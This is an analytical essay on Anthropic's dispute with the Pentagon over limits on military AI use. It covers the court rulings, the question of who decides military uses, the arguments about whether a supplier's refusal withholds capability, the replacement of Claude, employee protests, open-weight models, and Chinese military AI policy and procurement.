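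The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it saw no causal link between its advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the reasoning, which relies on the timeline. Anthropic had called for limits since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only after he had refused the clause. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but he found that its substance was a demand for access to Claude for every lawful purpose. He also held that prompt notice, followed by a fair chance to contest the exclusion, satisfied due process.

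Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not decide the free speech question. At the May hearing she had spoken of a "spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her about the statute. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words show that it had different threats in mind.

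The two rulings on the statutes can both be right, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary" and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". The two rulings on speech are harder to reconcile. Amodei's statement of February 26 both refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon's position, so the timing of the penalties doesn't show whether they were a response to the refusal or to the criticism. The majority explains well why the Pentagon acted when it did, but Lin explains better why the government did so much, since banning Claude at the Treasury does nothing to make a military system more reliable. However, the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is the easiest measure to defend as a response to the refusal.

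### Who should decide on military uses?

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the armed forces use AI. After the April order in Washington, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", CGTN reported. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and keeps a "private veto" over lawful operations.

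The Pentagon also fears that a supplier's limits could leave troops without help they need during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. This offered some flexibility, but a crew facing incoming missiles would have little time to call an executive. Officers also can't always tell in advance where the limits fall, because Anthropic and the Pentagon define autonomous weapons differently. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Even so, the bans could make officers hesitate over uses that the Pentagon does intend.

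Letting the contract expire might not have solved the problem, since other contractors build Claude into what they sell to the military. The government's lawyers argued that ordinary procurement powers could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with firms the government has suspended or debarred.

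The counterargument to the Pentagon is that a company does not command anyone by declining to sell something. The armed forces can still do whatever the law permits with other tools, and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. Anthropic set its two limits at the start, before the military depended on Claude, and the Pentagon wanted to change the terms. If elected officials want to make AI companies sell on the military's terms, Congress can debate a law that does so. The Defense Production Act may already give the government some of this power, but Hegseth chose not to test it.

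This reply holds only if other suppliers are willing to sell. If every leading developer refused the same use, the Pentagon could not buy the capability elsewhere, and a handful of executives would be setting military policy. But only a refusal that broad would be likely to keep the capability from the military for long. So a company can't easily claim both that the Pentagon loses nothing from its refusal and that the refusal restrains the Pentagon.

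The Pentagon has a good case for dropping a supplier whose terms it can't accept. It has a much weaker case for the government-wide ban and the boycott, which its own lawyers did not defend. The case for the exclusion under the 2018 act falls somewhere in between. The exclusion keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, which ending one contract would not do, but it also applies a label meant for security threats to a company that had offered to leave.

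### What the next company can expect

A company can campaign for limits on military AI, since both courts treat such advocacy as protected speech, but it is less safe when it refuses a contract term. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the Pentagon may exclude a company for refusing a term it considers essential to national security, even if the company refuses publicly and explains why. Officials who have read both rulings will presumably avoid insulting the company next time, which would make retaliation harder for a court to detect.

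The penalties may cost a company more than the lost contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the penalties. One partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had by then blocked most of the measures. A startup that sells mainly to the Pentagon would have far less other revenue to rely on.

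An exclusion's reach depends partly on how nervous contractors are. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, lists assurances that the Justice Department gave in the California case. The designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon or as a tool to write software for a military system. But those assurances concerned the older law. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Hegseth had no power to order a boycott, but if enough contractors give up the products, the effect will be much the same.

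A company with a very good product keeps some leverage. In April, while the exclusion under the 2018 act was in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may also affect companies that never refuse a contract. The majority counted Claude's trained refusals as evidence of a security risk, and OpenAI's safety training and classifiers could also block a request during an operation, even though OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

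On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

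Lin's permanent injunction does not fully settle the California case. The government appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August ruling. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin on free speech and the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a reason to take up the dispute. Even a final win for Anthropic in both cases would not decide whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to compel a company that refuses. Officials would have more reason to try if they could no longer exclude such a company.

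## What does a refusal by one company or its employees change?

A refusal keeps a capability from a military only until another supplier offers something as good. OpenAI announced its deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and by September 2026 most of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. A refusal can also affect the terms other companies sign and what their employees will accept.

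### "If we don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave this argument its best-known treatment in 1975. His paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research. But he adds, correctly, that if he turns the job down, someone else will do the work, so the weapons will still be built and he will lose the salary.

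Glover takes the argument seriously because he judges actions only by their consequences, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes. On that view, the scientist should compare the world in which he takes the job with the world in which he doesn't. If they are equally bad, taking the job wasn't wrong. The notes compare this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them, who would die either way.

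Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* attributes the appeal of the argument in its title partly to wishful thinking, since we mostly hear it from people who would lose something by refusing. A company that wants a contract has that motive too. This is a good reason to check whether another company would really do the work, but it doesn't show that none would. The essay also claims that, for a consequentialist, an act with bad consequences is wrong whatever other people would have done. Most consequentialists would disagree, because they compare an act with its alternatives.

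The premise that someone else will do the work is often the weakest part of the argument. A replacement may need a year to get a security clearance, or may build something worse. In either case, the refusal has hindered the military even if the work eventually gets done. A government can replace one chemist from a pool of thousands, but it has far fewer choices when it wants a frontier AI model.

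Refusals can also add up. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit can say he made no difference to anyone, yet the villagers all go hungry. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even though nobody could perceive that share. This supports refusing only up to a point, because a contract that one company declines usually goes to the next, whereas a bean that a bandit leaves stays in the bowl. Refusals add up only if so many suppliers refuse that the buyer runs out of good ones.

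Others hold that taking part can be wrong even if it changes nothing. Williams thought that Jim would be responsible for a killing he carried out himself in a way that he wouldn't be for one the captain carried out. In Philosophy Now, John Forge endorses refusing war research under any circumstances, partly because researchers can't control what later happens to their work. The atomic bomb, for example, has long outlasted the fears that led scientists to invent it. Forge also raises a hard case for his own position, a nuclear scientist in a country that a much larger nuclear power has branded a pariah.

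Avoiding complicity is a respectable reason for a company to stay out, but staying out may not protect anyone. Anthropic can't rely on this reason alone, because its stated objection to autonomous weapons is that today's models aren't reliable enough, which is a claim about outcomes. If a less careful supplier replaces Claude with a less reliable model, civilians could be worse off. A cautious company might do more good by staying and adjusting the safeguards, but only if it had enough say, which the contracts OpenAI and Google signed make doubtful.

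Several great powers have repeatedly used the same argument against a ban on autonomous weapons, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). A state has more at stake than a company when it refuses, because it fears losing a war rather than a contract.

### How much does a refusal withhold?

Suppose a military loses its best supplier and turns to a substitute that is worse at first but catches up at a steady rate. The loss is then roughly:

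capability withheld = ½ × initial performance gap × months until the substitute catches up

The half is there because a gap that shrinks steadily to zero averages half its starting size. The result is in months of the full capability, so a result of 1 means the military lost as much as if it had gone without the capability entirely for one month.

In one example with invented numbers, a single company refuses, and the next-best model is 10 percent worse and catches up in 8 months. The refusal withholds ½ × 0.10 × 8 = 0.4 months of the capability, or about twelve days. In a second invented example, all the leading developers refuse together, and the military has to use a substitute that starts 30 percent behind and needs 24 months to catch up. This refusal withholds ½ × 0.30 × 24 = 3.6 months, nine times as much, because the gap is three times as large and lasts three times as long.

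The same numbers may explain why a joint refusal is hard to maintain. If one leading developer abandons the refusal, the loss falls back to about 0.4 months and that developer gets the contracts. A company that refuses alone gives up a lot of money to withhold very little, unless it expects others to follow.

The formula depends on the gap closing steadily. If a substitute can't be used until after a security review, the military loses a full month of the capability for every month it waits. If the refusing company keeps improving its own product, the substitute may never catch up. With a permanent gap of 10 percent, the military would lose the equivalent of 1.2 months of capability every year. The loss also begins only when the military's access ends, which may be long after the company announces its refusal.

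The gap between the leading companies' models is also hard to measure. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, an essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that these models are close to interchangeable. Users prefer one company's best model to lower-ranked rivals only about six times out of ten, where five would be a tie. But that figure reflects ordinary use, and differences that are minor in drafting emails may matter much more in sorting intelligence. In Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a Pentagon official said Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

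The measure also omits much of what refusers hope to achieve. A refusal can help stigmatise a use, and the stigma may outlast any shortage, as supporters hoped when companies stopped producing landmines and cluster munitions. It can also set a precedent by giving other companies a contract clause to copy, although a government that punishes the refuser sets a precedent too. Finally, it can affect where talented people work, since an engineer who won't build weapons may move to a company that has promised not to build them.

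The effect of losing the equivalent of twelve days of capability also depends on when the loss occurs. It is a nuisance if it is spread over eight peaceful months, but in the first two weeks of a war it could cause deaths, including those of civilians whom better intelligence would have spared. The measure covers only capability, and whether withholding it does any good depends on what the military would have done with it.

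### Project Maven and Microsoft's cloud

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known case of employees forcing a company to refuse military work, and the programme continued without Google. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work and about a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019.

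Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, cite Maven as a case in which employee protests halted a company's contracts. The protests did halt Google's contracts, but the Pentagon continued the work with other suppliers. Palantir took over much of it, and its Maven Smart System became one of the main systems through which the military used Claude. NATO has also bought the Maven Smart System. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how such systems grew from narrow image recognition into tools that combine data, support targeting and assist with planning.

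The measure can't be calculated reliably for Maven, because there is no good public estimate of how far Google's successors lagged behind it. The loss was probably small. Google worked to the end of its contract, so the Pentagon had about nine months to find replacements, and the programme later did far more than Google's employees had objected to.

The protest changed Google more than it changed the Pentagon. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted more than six years, and those were years in which one of the world's most capable AI companies held back. Then Google dropped the pledge, and in 2026 it accepted "any lawful government purpose". This fits what Pi and colleagues found in the 43 disputes over AI that they studied, where success was often "partial, reversible, or limited in scope". They advise campaigners to treat carrying out a concession as a separate stage that needs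 continued pressure. (They chose well-documented cases, so their results don't tell us how often protests succeed in general.)

The publicity around Maven may also have made AI companies seem less willing to do military work than they are. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) concludes that most commercial AI companies appear willing to work with the Pentagon. If so, the Pentagon can usually replace a company that refuses.

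Microsoft's refusal in September 2025 was narrower. The company disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The dispute concerned surveillance rather than autonomous weapons, and Microsoft kept other business with the Israeli military. But the case shows that a cloud company can enforce its terms after a sale, which a company that hands over software often can't. Enforcement also depends heavily on someone noticing a breach. Journalists found the evidence here, but they could find much less on a classified American network.

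### Replacing Claude

Claude looked much harder to replace than Google had been. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company in late 2024 to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use. When the dispute became public in February 2026, Claude was still the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems. A senior official admitted to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

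President Trump's order of February 27 gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Within hours, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. In early March, Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026) relayed a CBS News report that the military was still using Claude in the war. The order permitted this use during the phase-out period.

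The war didn't depend on the uses that Anthropic refused. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that acts by itself. Claude turned masses of unstructured data into readable intelligence and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Its output may well have influenced which targets officers chose, but Anthropic allowed that. The war is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon valued Claude for permitted work, but it provides very little evidence about whether withholding Claude from autonomous weapons made a difference.

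The Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's Claude in March, including in the Iran operations. Officials expected the replacement to take more than a month and were turning to OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud (heise online, *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). Progress was also slow on the unclassified side, where ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

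On September 10 Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved "months ago". The president's six-month deadline had passed on August 27 and the chief information officer's 180-day deadline in the first days of September, so the Pentagon narrowly missed both. The appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25, five days before Michael's target date (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A win for Anthropic would have come too late to keep Claude in most of those systems.

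A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that changing the model itself was the easy part. But the Pentagon had to remove Claude from each system separately, and every replacement needed security reviews and approvals. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Staff also had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model made, and Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's instead.

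Even so, the Pentagon seems to have lost little capability in those months, because it could keep using Claude until a substitute was ready. Amodei had offered to help with the transition so that military operations would not suffer, and Anthropic couldn't have switched off a model the Pentagon had already deployed. The measure counts from the day Claude was removed from each system, and by then the Pentagon could have a tested replacement ready.

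An immediate cut-off would have left an initial gap of close to 100 percent, because the classified networks had no other frontier model. If substitutes had then taken two months to close it (another invented figure), the military would have lost the equivalent of a full month of the capability, concentrated in the opening weeks of a war. Anthropic's refusal set the military back less than it might have, partly because the company didn't want to disrupt the work it supported.

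It is hard to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. He may be right, but he was Anthropic's opponent in the dispute and had good reason to say the move had gone well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That isn't good evidence of a gap between the models either, because the official blamed GenAI.mil, which at the time didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their inbox.

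The refusal affected a competitor's terms. Scientific American reports that OpenAI initially accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff. Anthropic's example presumably helped by giving critics something to compare OpenAI's contract with. But OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons, which matters more for a weapons norm, remained conditional.

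Schneier and Sanders admire Amodei's stand but call it "primarily posturing", partly because Anthropic knew what kind of customer the Pentagon was when it took the money. They think the Pentagon can reasonably demand products that meet its needs, and that a public that dislikes autonomous warfare should pass laws against it. Duffy agrees that a company's terms of service should not determine how a country fights, and wants Congress to set the boundaries. A law would clearly be a firmer limit than a contract, but I don't think that makes a public refusal useless while no such law exists.

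In the longer run the episode may make refusals weaker, because the Pentagon will probably depend less on the next company to refuse. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it, and the Pentagon now has several. Wei and Shu want militaries to go further and put their own software between commercial models and commanders. This software would assign tasks, apply the rules, keep the records and require human approval, and the military could swap out the commercial model. They suggest asking of any system whether the mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. Their paper is conceptual and reports no trials, but the White House memorandum of June 2026 has much the same goal.

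Contractors reacted faster than the Pentagon did. Within days of the ban, ten start-ups backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Small companies with few systems can switch quickly, which is one more reason to expect a refusal to leave only a short gap.

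### When employees have leverage

Many AI researchers say they would refuse to work on autonomous weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the survey, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. The respondents also broadly supported Google's decision to leave Maven.

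Fewer people would probably resign than say they would. At Google, the dozen or so who left amounted to about 0.3 percent of those who signed the petition. The comparison is rough, because Maven analysed footage and did not fire weapons, and because Google gave way before most signatories had to decide whether to resign. The survey is also seven years old and predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, which may have made some researchers more willing to do defence work.

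In early 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed open letters urging their employers to keep the limits that Anthropic was defending, and some joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Appealing to several companies at once is sensible when a military can replace any one that refuses, since a joint refusal would withhold much more. But neither employer joined Anthropic's refusal, and both signed agreements with the Pentagon. The brief had a more modest aim, and it carried some weight because its signatories worked for companies that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

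Employees who protest can also lose their jobs. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that it shares with Amazon. It dismissed more in the following days, for a total of about 50 according to the organisers, and the contract continued.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Maven, a small contract that the company could let lapse at little cost. Nimbus was worth far more, so dropping it in 2024 would have been expensive, and the sit-ins against it involved far fewer people. Pi and colleagues list coalitions, public visibility, the institution's own costs and benefits, and the availability of alternatives among the factors that shaped the outcomes of the 43 disputes they studied.

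Employees have the most leverage when a project needs their particular skills and the company can't quickly replace them. General-purpose models have weakened that leverage. Maven needed engineers to adapt image recognition to drone footage, and they could decline. The people who train ChatGPT or Gemini build a model for many customers, including the military. An engineer who objects to military use has no separate military task to turn down and may have to leave the company. Staff with security clearances do the work specific to the military, and they have presumably accepted it.

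Leverage is also greatest before the company signs a contract. During the negotiations in February, Axios reported that the companies might fear a revolt like the one at Google. After signing, leaving the contract means breaking a promise to a powerful customer, and secrecy keeps most employees from learning what the military does with the product. OpenAI's changes on surveillance are a partial exception because they came after the deal, though within days and while the public was still paying attention.

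Protest is least likely at the companies that build the weapons. A former Navy SEAL founded Shield AI, an American start-up, after a career in which one of the greatest dangers was entering a building without knowing who was inside. People who join such a company mostly know what it makes and approve of it. Employees of the big AI developers can slow the supply of general-purpose models to the military, but they have little influence over the firms that would put software into a drone.

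### Open-weight models

A supplier can't withdraw an open-weight model once a military has downloaded it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that this makes open models the best instrument of government control. A government that holds the parameters doesn't depend on a company's policies or financial health. The Pentagon had deployed dozens of open-weight models by March 2026, according to Schneier on Security. It would therefore still have AI even if every large developer refused to supply it.

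Grogan also claims that open models have matched commercial ones for most tasks. But they could still lag in specialised government work, where even Claude's commercial rivals were behind in February. He adds that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from China, and the Pentagon would have security worries about relying on those.

If open models always stay somewhat behind closed ones in specialised work, the formula gives a loss for as long as the refusal lasts. But many military tasks don't get harder as AI improves. Once an open model summarises reports well enough for an intelligence officer, a better closed model adds little, so the refusal no longer matters for that task.

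The parameters also come without the setup and support that made Claude slow to remove. Someone has to install the model on a classified network, get it through security reviews, connect it to the military's data and fix it when it fails. Contractors such as Palantir can do this, but it takes time and money, and the developer's own engineers usually know the model best. For demanding analysis on classified networks, a downloaded model still can't easily replace a frontier company that provides support.

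These limitations matter much less for the weapons themselves. A drone that hunts for armoured vehicles needs a small image-recognition program that runs on a cheap processor when the radio link fails, not a model that can summarise intelligence reports. A military or a drone manufacturer can build such a program from open software, and OpenAI's cloud-only models couldn't do the job because they need a connection. A refusal by the frontier developers is more likely to matter when a large model directs many weapons at once over a network, because the best models may have a real advantage there and the military has fewer substitutes.

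## Do militaries and suppliers outside the United States refuse the same uses?

Some Chinese AI companies' written terms prohibit more military uses than Anthropic refused. DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, released one in December 2024 under a licence that barred all military use. But by March 2025 a Chinese military unit was asking contractors for a system that worked with DeepSeek's models. In other countries, suppliers may not be free to refuse. Russian law obliges companies to accept military orders, and the Israeli and Turkish states control some of the best-known makers of loitering munitions.

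### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into unacceptable ones, which a treaty could prohibit, and acceptable ones, which each country would regulate for itself. An unacceptable weapon has five traits at once:

- It carries enough explosive to kill.
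- No human intervenes in its task or controls it at any stage.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Few commanders would want a weapon with the last three traits. The twenty munitions that hunt for armoured vehicles over an inhabited district for six hours are lethal, and nobody picks their targets. But they attack only what looks like armour and they don't learn, so China's ban would not cover them. If the commander couldn't recall them, they wouldn't be acceptable either, because China's working paper says that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

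Gerald Mako similarly objects in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five traits leaves out many systems China is developing. He also argues that China's position fits human supervision of a weapon better than human approval of each target. China kept the five-trait test unchanged through the 2025 talks. It supports a binding treaty only "when the conditions are mature", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025).

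Chinese officials sound stricter when they discuss the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies. He said that all relevant weapons must stay under human control and objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies (China Daily, 2026). His statement is reliable evidence of what China wants other countries to hear, but a Chinese officer couldn't use it to work out which weapons need whose approval. China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09.

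### What the Chinese military is buying

The best public evidence of what the Chinese military wants is its own tenders. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for decision-support systems, including some for targeting, and one was for software that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA hopes such systems will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers, so it has reason to automate more than an army that trusts its officers' judgment.

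Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably experiments. None was for a major weapon, but the researchers had no access to classified documents and largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later reports, so the absence of such requests isn't evidence of restraint.

The PLA also wants commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes tenders for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another tender was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. This could be the use OpenAI says it rules out, a large model directing autonomous weapons over a network, depending on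 whether the vehicles are armed and who picks the targets.

Estimates of how often the PLA asks for DeepSeek in tenders differ. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these tenders in six months. Reuters counted about a dozen in 2025, according to Taiwan News, and could not verify all those that Cheung and Lau had seen. Both numbers are small for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters also acknowledged, in its report in the Taipei Times (2025), that it could not establish whether all the products it found in Chinese papers, patents and tenders had been built.

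These tenders are stronger evidence than a parade or a propaganda video, because the PLA published them to attract bids. But they show only what a unit requested, not what arrived or how the unit used it. McFaul and Bresnick also cite them to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and readers can't easily check the original tenders.

Some PLA researchers doubt that the models are ready. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an army artillery academy who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. (The same experts reportedly preferred V3 for small drones because it is more compact than DeepSeek's R1, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, so their technical claims need some caution.) The Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* reports a similar doubt from Jiang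 Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai. Commenting on the Anthropic dispute, he reportedly said that today's language models are not predictable or robust enough for lethal autonomous weapons, which is nearly the same reason Amodei gave. People in China can evidently make the reliability argument in public, at least in a technical paper or about an American model.

The weapons China has shown in public do not choose and attack targets on their own. In March 2026 state television broadcast an urban warfare drill with a four-legged "Robot Wolf" that can carry small missiles and grenade launchers. According to Kharon, an American company that investigates sanctions risks, the broadcaster said the machine could find and aim at targets by itself but left the final decision to strike to humans. If so, it is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Singleton, Burnham and colleagues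 (2026), who write for a hawkish Washington think tank, say in *China's War Wolves* that these robots "are not propaganda props". Their claim is hard to test because China hasn't fought a major war since 1979. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed the PLA still training with robot dogs and drones in August 2026, but there is no public record of these robots in combat.

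### Can a Chinese company refuse?

Chinese law gives the state broad power to demand help from companies. Under Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017), every organisation must support and cooperate with intelligence work. According to the data company WireScreen, Article 77 of the National Security Law requires companies to give "necessary support" and other assistance to state security agencies and the relevant military bodies. The same law defines national security broadly enough to include sustained economic development, as DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* shows.

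Neither article plainly orders a company to sell the army a weapon or to adapt a model for one. The Defense Production Act gives American officials a comparable power, which may or may not cover AI models. But Anthropic could publish its refusal, sue the government within days of receiving the formal notice, and win in one court, while a Chinese company would have to sue in courts that answer to the Communist Party, as the army does.

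Two Chinese companies prohibit military use of their models in their licences. The licence DeepSeek (2023) wrote for its models forbids using them "for military use in any way", and DeepSeek (2024) applied it to V3. *The glm-4-9b License*, from Zhipu, rules out "any military or illegal purposes". Both bans are much broader than Anthropic's two exclusions because they cover military translation and logistics as well as weapons.

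These licence restrictions are also much harder to enforce. DeepSeek reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, but it can't reach a copy that runs on someone else's computers. It would have to sue, and its licence requires disputes to be heard in the courts of Hangzhou, its home city. PLA researchers had already ignored an American licence of this kind. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* relays a Reuters report that six researchers, two of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use with 100,000 records of military conversations.

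DeepSeek soon dropped its refusal. In January 2025, less than a month after V3 appeared, it released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. A contractor can therefore build a targeting tool on R1 without breaking any promise to DeepSeek. The company may have chosen this licence to please the government, but the licence is also popular with programmers and easy for foreign businesses to accept. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about military use, according to *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*.

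### Unitree and the robot makers' pledge

Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes cheap robot dogs, went further than a licence and made a public promise. In October 2022 it signed an open letter with Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics, according to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). The six companies wrote, "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots". They also promised not to help others arm the robots and, "when possible", to review what customers intended to do with them. The letter set up no inspections or penalties.

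Armies put weapons on Unitree's robots anyway. The first documented case was in November 2023, when US Marines tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher, according to Kharon. In 2024 Chinese state television showed Unitree's robots carrying rifles in a joint exercise with Cambodia. In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with Unitree's logo fired a rifle at a target.

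Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, thinks Unitree "isn't really lying". Kharon could not determine how the PLA got the robots, and anyone can buy the consumer models on Amazon.

The evidence about Unitree's customers is more damaging. Kharon found that at least eight universities that bought its robots hold licences for classified defence research or production. One of them, North University of China, has long been known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, the university wrote that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may never have seen those documents, but the buyer's reputation should have prompted the review that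 Unitree had promised.

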